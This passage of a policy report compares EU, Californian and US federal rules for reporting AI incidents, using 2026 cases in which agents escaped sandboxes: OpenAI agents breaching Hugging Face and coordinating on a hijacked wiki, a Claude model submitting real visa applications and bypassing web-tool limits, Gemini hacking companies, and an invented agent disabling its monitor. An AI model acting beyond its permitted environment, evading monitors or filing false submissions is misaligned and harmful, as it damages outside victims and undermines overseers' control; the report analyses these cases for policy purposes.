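A developer must tell the AI Office about serious incidents, and about possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay", in the words of Article 55(1)(c) that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. DLA Piper (2025) quotes them:

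- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". The forklift accident that broke a worker's leg might not be serious enough here, although any bodily injury will do in California.
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". A power cut that engineers repair by the next morning could be serious without being irreversible.
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". For agents that get into other people's computers, the likeliest example is data-protection law.
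- "serious harm to property or the environment". The definition sets no minimum in euros.

The EU's definition is much broader than California's, which would not require a report of the invented payments firm's $30 million loss. In the EU, the loss could well count as serious harm to property, and the word "indirectly" would help answer the objection that the agent only silenced the alarm and did not create the fault.

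The definition is also vague. DLA Piper writes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or barely described, and that industry has criticised this. A loss of €50,000 could close a small shop but would barely affect a bank, and the definition leaves unclear whether "serious" depends on the victim.

The EU applies the same definition to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists creating an early warning system for the authorities as one purpose of incident reporting for these systems. A trigger based on harm can provide early warning where harm is frequent and small, because the first few cases alert officials to the rest. It works poorly for loss of control, because the first serious case might be the one that people most needed to prevent.

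### Cybersecurity breaches

The Code fills part of this gap by making a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if none of the four harms has occurred. Such breaches include cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights, and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control.

Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the remaining harms. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A shorter deadline for a breach than for a death makes sense because intruders may still be inside a system when the report arrives, which gives officials more chance of limiting the damage.

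The first report can be incomplete. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. They must also look for incidents in outside sources such as press reports and research papers, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

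The Code differs most from California's rules when weights are stolen. In the earlier example of a theft on March 1 that injured nobody until September, the deadline would be March 6 under the Code, compared with September 25 in California.

However, this wider category has less legal force than the Act. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. Developers can decline to sign the Code and show compliance another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

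A signatory that missed the five-day deadline would break a commitment, and the Commission could treat that as a sign that the company was not complying with Article 55. But to defend a fine, the Commission might have to persuade the EU's courts that a breach without any of the four harms is a serious incident under the Act itself. The courts make the final decision on that, and neither the Commission nor the Code's drafters can add a fifth harm to the Act.

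### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (October 2026), Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The full title ends with "If We're Lucky", and under Article 3(49), whether an incident is reportable could depend on luck.

OpenAI's agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face. If any of them held personal data about people in the EU, somebody may have infringed data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. There would be no such infringement if all five held only astronomical images, even though the agents, the flaws they exploited and the failure to contain them would be the same. Damage to property similarly depends on chance, since these agents were looking for clues about a test and were not trying to delete files.

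Fischer and Presta disagree, writing that the definition arguably does not cover the breach because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. They cite Bastians and Herbosch in support, although those two describe the breach as reportable. The positions are compatible if the breach falls outside the four harms but within the Commission's wider reading.

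Based on the published facts, Fischer and Presta are probably right about the four harms, though the question is close. Hugging Face cut off the agents within days, so any disruption was reversible. The agents copied private source code, but the company still has a copy, and nobody has published the cost of the clean-up. If that cost was high enough, the incident could count as serious harm to property.

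The Code's category fits much better, because breaking into another company's servers and running commands there is a serious cyberattack by any ordinary standard. OpenAI had signed the Code and confirmed its models' role on July 20, so its deadline under the Code was July 25, ten days before California's would have been.

An earlier event might have mattered more. On July 5, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to report it by July 10, the day before agents first got into Hugging Face. That would have given little warning, and OpenAI could have argued that a breach of its own research network was not serious. But to file the report, someone at the company would have had to work out how the agents had taken control.

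Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly. Its *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, in part by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

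Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another case to the Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly took control of a German website in May. When asked about it, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis took this to be a report about the website, but Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach and not the website, so Regnier may have been referring to the breach.

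The website Hennis analyzed is harder to fit into the Act's definition of a serious incident than the Hugging Face breach. The agents' use of the site caused no deaths or disruption to critical infrastructure, and no published account pointed to an infringement of fundamental rights. The site was a dormant wiki, and filling it with messages between agents falls far short of serious harm to property. But the agents were using somebody else's site as a message board about two months before other agents, coordinating in much the same way, attacked Hugging Face. That made the website more useful as a warning than a report about the breach itself.

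To make borderline reports easier, the Code has signatories recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis argues that without this clause, a developer facing an ambiguous event would have an obvious reason to call it minor. The clause makes reporting less risky, but the developer still decides whether an event is serious.

### Models that nobody has released

Much of the AI Act applies only once a developer has put a model on the market, so a broader definition of harm would not have settled whether developers must report incidents involving unreleased models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, bases this argument on three definitions. A "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is somebody who places a model on the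 market. "Placing on the market" means making it available in the EU for the first time. The duty to report falls on providers of such models, so it does not seem to cover a model still in the laboratory.

This matters for the breach because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Another provision of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The attack on a real company does not seem to count as such testing, because the Act defines it as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI intended the agents to stay in their sandbox.

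The first answer to this argument is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part in the breach. The exclusion covers testing *before* a model reaches the market, so it should not apply to tests of a model that is already there. OpenAI could reply that it was testing Sol without the filters it uses in its products, though the underlying model was the same. The first answer also holds only if Sol was available in the EU. The Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available there (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

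The other answer relies on the duty to assess risk. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of these models as well as from their sale and use. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

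This is a reasonable reading for a company that already sells powerful models, since an agent that escapes from its research network can hurt the same people as one that escapes from its product. Its weak point is that "development" refers to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Huxiu argues that a prototype is not a general-purpose model in the Act's sense. A court would have to decide whether the broad duty or the narrow definition prevails. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act reached that far.

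If the doubters are right, a developer could run its most dangerous model internally for a year without having to file an incident report about it with the EU. American state laws cover internal use somewhat better. Huxiu notes that Illinois's law expressly covers development, and large developers in California must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the main disclosure duties in those laws begin when a developer deploys a model.

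### What the AI Office has done

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, three weeks after agents first got into Hugging Face. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

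The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests, so they were a general check rather than a response to one company's conduct.

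The Commission took a harder tone in September. Cornelißen quotes Regnier as saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. These powers would have done little about the prototype, because the Commission cannot recall a model that nobody has sold, and OpenAI had already stopped all work with the prototype in July.

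In October the inquiry focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent each company a request for information, Constantin writes, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

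The press accounts give no detailed reasons for that judgement, but the Commission's questions suggest what was missing. According to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected EU-based organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists further questions from November about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

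A developer that publishes a report on one incident chooses which incident to describe and where the account begins. The question of how many incidents there were in total is therefore a good one, especially since California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public.

Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office has opened an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. As of December 6, the Commission had not opened proceedings, fined anyone, or ruled on whether the breach was a serious incident.

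### The EU and California compared

| | California (SB 53) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Training that brings a model under the rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Reportable although nobody is hurt | Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk; a catastrophe of over $1 billion | Serious harm to property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights; under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach |
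| Deadline | 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Near misses | Developers need not list them | Signatories must take them into account when they assess risk |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both definitions depend mainly on harm, and both leave the developer to judge first whether an event qualifies. Neither clearly required OpenAI to report that its agents had reached the internet in May. Such a report would have given far more warning than one about the breach.

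California and the EU differ more in what happens after that judgement. California's emergency office concluded that the breach was not reportable, and its role under SB 53 largely ended there. The AI Office received a report that OpenAI may not have been required to file, found the company's documents inadequate and demanded more. It did not have to settle the meaning of "serious incident" first, because the Act lets the Commission request information to check compliance with any of a developer's duties. The possible fine, which could reach €600 million for a developer with €20 billion in yearly revenue, also gives a company more reason to answer carefully.

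The EU has not acted faster than California, though. California's attorney general had no reporting violation to rely on either, but he sued in November under older laws, while the Commission was still reading replies in December. The Commission has to apply a new law that no court has interpreted, and if it fined OpenAI over the prototype, the company would have a serious argument that the Act did not apply.

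Officials can also make little use of a power to demand documents if they do not know what to ask for. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems incident. Uuk reports that The Future Society and other civil-society groups have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, for example about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The AI Office also has a whistleblower channel, through which it could learn of some incidents that a developer notices but decides are not serious.

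## Reporting incidents that injured no one: federal demands and proposals

The argument over the Hugging Face breach was about whether an attack on a company had done enough damage to count. In October 2026, US federal officials took up a case that involved almost no damage. Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 that a model it was testing had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the form on the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not hacked or compromised its systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

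Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the live website and submitted it. Anthropic discovered the incomplete applications in late September, about four months after the first was submitted.

On October 9, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Its models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-reading tool. Anthropic wrote that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were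 much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### The visa applications under each trigger

A capability threshold would not have singled out this model. Filling in a web form is an ordinary skill that customers pay for, so a threshold low enough to cover it would cover nearly every agent on the market. A rule based on realized harm would not have applied either, because the applications injured no one and the department did not act on them.

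Whether an event trigger would have applied depends on its wording. SB 53 covers deception of the developer, but the false applications went to the State Department. SB 1047 and New York's near-miss rule, since replaced, both covered acts that no user had requested, but they also required a link to a large disaster. Twenty unprocessed forms are poor evidence of such a link, so even the broadest state rules on near misses probably would not have covered this incident.

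The applications were still a useful warning that a model unable to finish a task in a practice environment may seek out the real one, which next time could be a payment page or the controls of a machine. An Anthropic model had already caused another incident in July, when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

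A duty to report would not by itself have prevented any of this. Most such duties begin when the developer discovers an incident, and all 20 applications had been submitted by late September. If somebody had noticed the first one in May and cut off web access then, the other 19 would not have reached the department. A rule would have to require monitoring as well as reporting to achieve that.

### What federal officials asked for

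President Trump and six AI companies had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super intelligence" (or SI) is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines are calendar dates, so they apply whether or not a company's models have misbehaved.

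According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the visa applications prompted the first "action" of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and three other senior officials lead it. On October 9 they announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". They did not define "incident", cite a law that required disclosure or state a penalty.

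The task force adopted its charter on October 15, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That began a 120-day period, ending around February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, received the job of building a system through which AI companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. (A jailbreak is a user's trick for getting a model to ignore its rules, so it belongs to misuse and not to autonomy risk.)

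Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. The main law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. Trump has called the September accord "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding.

Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against developers that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat may be effective, because losing foreign sales could cost a developer far more than the $1 million maximum fine under SB 53. But companies cannot know in advance which events they must report or what will happen if they don't.

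The most careful federal definition is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The federal standards institute and two security agencies published it on October 16. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep people in control. The event counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects an outsider. An action that an attacker tricked the agent into taking does not count as uninstructed.

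| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 29 | No, although companies signed it | Calendar deadlines; no incident needed |
| Task force's demand, October 9 | The task force says so, but cited no law or penalty | "Incidents involving their models", with no definition |
| Michael's reporting system, assigned October 15 | Unclear | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems |
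| Key practices, October 16 | No | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight; near misses |

Hoefer thinks the visa case closely resembles a control incident, and the text supports this. The model acted without instructions and left the practice environment its task was confined to. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May would also count, as would the invented network agent's decision in June to switch off its monitor. An event doesn't have to injure anyone or increase the risk of a catastrophe to count as a control incident.

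The practices also define a *near-miss* more narrowly than this report has so far. It is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If the network agent had tried to switch off its monitor and a password had stopped it, that would be a near-miss. Switching the monitor off is a control incident even if no harm follows.

The agencies want developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and strengthen containment before restarting work. They also want developers to notify affected parties, the government and the public. The agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor the models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress earlier that month that frontier companies relied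 almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because people could not read all the data.

The definition's weak point is the word "significant". NIST, NSA and CISA ask each developer to set its own criteria for incidents and near-misses, and leave a common severity score to future work. Anthropic could therefore have classed 20 incomplete forms as insignificant without contradicting the text. More federal guidance may follow. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities among subjects for further work.

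### How quickly companies report when they can choose

Another incident in 2026 gives some idea of what voluntary reporting produces. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

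In the other case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. This delay is not directly comparable to OpenAI's delay in telling the victim. The public can usually wait longer than a victim, who may need to change passwords or close a security hole the same day.

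Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications roughly one to two weeks after finding them. OpenAI announced its models' role in the Hugging Face breach one day after confirming it. Hugging Face had made the attack public by then, so OpenAI could not have kept their role secret for long. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they leave out any incident that a company found and never disclosed.

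A mandatory deadline would have forced earlier notice in the Medicare case only if the law had counted the breach as an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by almost four weeks, but it applies to the same narrow list of incidents as California's. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws.

### Proposals to make near misses reportable

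GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, makes seven recommendations to state and EU lawmakers. Two concern which events reporting rules should include: near misses, and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Together these would cover most of what happened inside OpenAI in May and June, before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

GovAI also recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to the company responsible. With better tracing, Hugging Face could have learned sooner whose models had attacked it. GovAI proposes mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failure, somebody would check that they had done so, and other companies would learn the lessons. Finally,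 GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.

Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report whatever is most likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk. They suggest including unexpected events, events that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. A developer would have to report the theft of a model even if the theft had harmed nobody.

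On this test, the first visa application is worth reporting because it revealed an unexpected way for a model to leave a practice environment. The nineteenth application in August deserves much less attention, except as evidence of how often this happens. Arnold and Llerena accept that some kinds of event will become less important to report once people understand them, so they would let an agency revise the list.

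The test would be hard to apply as a legal rule. A developer would have to judge what officials already knew, and a company with a reason to stay silent could always claim that its incident would surprise nobody. The test works better as an instruction to the agency that writes the list. The agency could turn it into specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, disabling a monitor or acting on an outsider's system. Developers would then only have to check whether one of these had occurred.

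OpenAI also supported a change, asking in August for a stronger SB 53. The request weakens the argument that developers could not cope with a wider duty. It came just after the breach, when the company had good reason to show that it favoured regulation, and a stronger law would also bind its competitors.

### Too many reports, with too little in them

The most practical objection to a wider duty is that it would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. The number of reports could be large. According to Johnson, many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026.

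If there were 3,000 reports and an official needed half an hour to read each one, the reading would take 1,500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for three officials. That would be affordable, but investigating every case would be too expensive. If each investigation used as much access to AI models as Wijk and colleagues had for the July breach (about $400,000 worth), 3,000 investigations would use $1.2 billion worth. Someone therefore has to define GovAI's phrase "sufficiently serious" narrowly enough to exclude nearly every case.

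Near-misses in the federal sense would be far more numerous. If a company's agents tried to reach forbidden internet addresses 1,000 times a day and the block nearly always held, reporting each attempt separately would be pointless. Arnold and Llerena would let companies report some information periodically and in aggregate. A quarterly table could record about 90,000 attempts and the number that got through. If that number rose from 9 in one quarter to 90 in the next, officials could see this important change in a single line of the table.

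Rules could also set different duties for different events. Arnold and Llerena would require a rapid response only for a small number of the most severe incidents. Where a full report would distract staff from containing the problem, a company could send a short notice first and supply the details later. OpenAI's reason for the delay in Australia would not justify withholding such a notice, since a company does not need to finish its investigation before telling a victim that something has happened.

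The objection to vague wording is harder to meet. Governor Hochul raised it against New York's first text, and "significant uninstructed actions" is no more precise. Arnold and Llerena reply that light duties can cover a wider range of events, while the narrower categories in today's laws are better suited to more burdensome disclosures. An unnecessary short report does little harm, whereas officials may never hear of an important event that a company wrongly leaves out. But this reply fails if companies can also be fined heavily under the same vague term, because they would then need lawyers to examine every case.

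### The incentive not to look

A developer cannot report what it has not noticed, so a reporting duty can reward poor monitoring. Suppose one company reads its agents' logs and finds 80 incidents, while another reads none of its own and finds two. If officials and customers compare the totals, the careful company looks 40 times as dangerous. Arnold and Llerena describe a version of this problem in which companies do better by assessing less, because a duty begins only with a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

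Candid reporting also carries legal risk. Hoefer notes that a good incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. California's attorney general has already cited one of OpenAI's own reports in his lawsuit against the company. When Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force publicly called the conduct "fraudulent" and warned the whole industry about delayed notification. A company that had looked less carefully for such conduct would have avoided this criticism.

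Minimum requirements for monitoring and record-keeping are the most direct remedy, because companies could no longer choose not to look for incidents. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data would help, since an auditor could search the records for incidents the company had missed. Safe harbours address the other part of the problem, which is what happens to a company after it finds an incident.

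Hoefer argues that mature safety systems study close calls because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, which a single accident does not show. The best-known system of this kind is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected reports of close calls and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. It has received more than two million reports, in recent years about 100,000 a year, and NASA removes names before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

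The volume is encouraging, since 100,000 reports a year is far more than the 3,000 in the example above. But the protections would not transfer easily to AI. There are tens of thousands of airline pilots, so removing a name usually hides who made the mistake. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a description of the incident might identify the company even without its name. Aggregated figures would hide more, but they would leave out the detail that investigators need.

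NASA also cannot punish the pilots who write to it, which is partly why they trust it with their mistakes. The planned federal system for AI would be quite different from NASA's if companies had to report to Michael, who has threatened them with export controls. NIST would be a more natural recipient because it sets standards but does not enforce them. The October practices already provide channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA.

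A safe harbour for AI companies would need limits like those in aviation. It could waive fines for an event that a company reported promptly, but not for one it had caused deliberately or concealed. Victims should still be able to claim compensation. Otherwise, a company that negligently let its AI hack a business could report the event and leave the business to cover the losses. Some legal exposure would remain, so companies would still have a reason to write cautious reports. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot programme is sensible because nobody knows how much protection companies would need to report candidly.

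### Secrets

Incident reports can also expose information that ought to stay private. An account of how an agent broke into a server may help a criminal do the same, and a description of a training set-up may help a competitor. Anthropic left the affected organisations out of its October report because they had asked it to, and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The report described the kinds of thing Claude had done, but readers had to learn from officials and journalists that the State Department was involved.

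Arnold and Llerena reply that laws should set clear confidentiality rules and that officials should share reports with people who can act on them. The reports that state laws now require contain little worth stealing, since they include not much more than the date and a brief summary. That is also too little to show what matters after a breach, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether similar incidents had happened before. More useful reports would be more sensitive, so stronger reporting duties must come with stronger protection. One way to do this is to give officials the full account and publish a version without the technical details once the victim has fixed the vulnerability.

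Too much secrecy would keep incident reports from people who could act on them. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even though a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to respond to a national security threat. They want states to pass this information to the federal government, and the United States to exchange some of it with allies. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement. Without such arrangements, officials in one place could have a report that an agent had learned to escape its sandbox while the people responsible for its next target had not been told.
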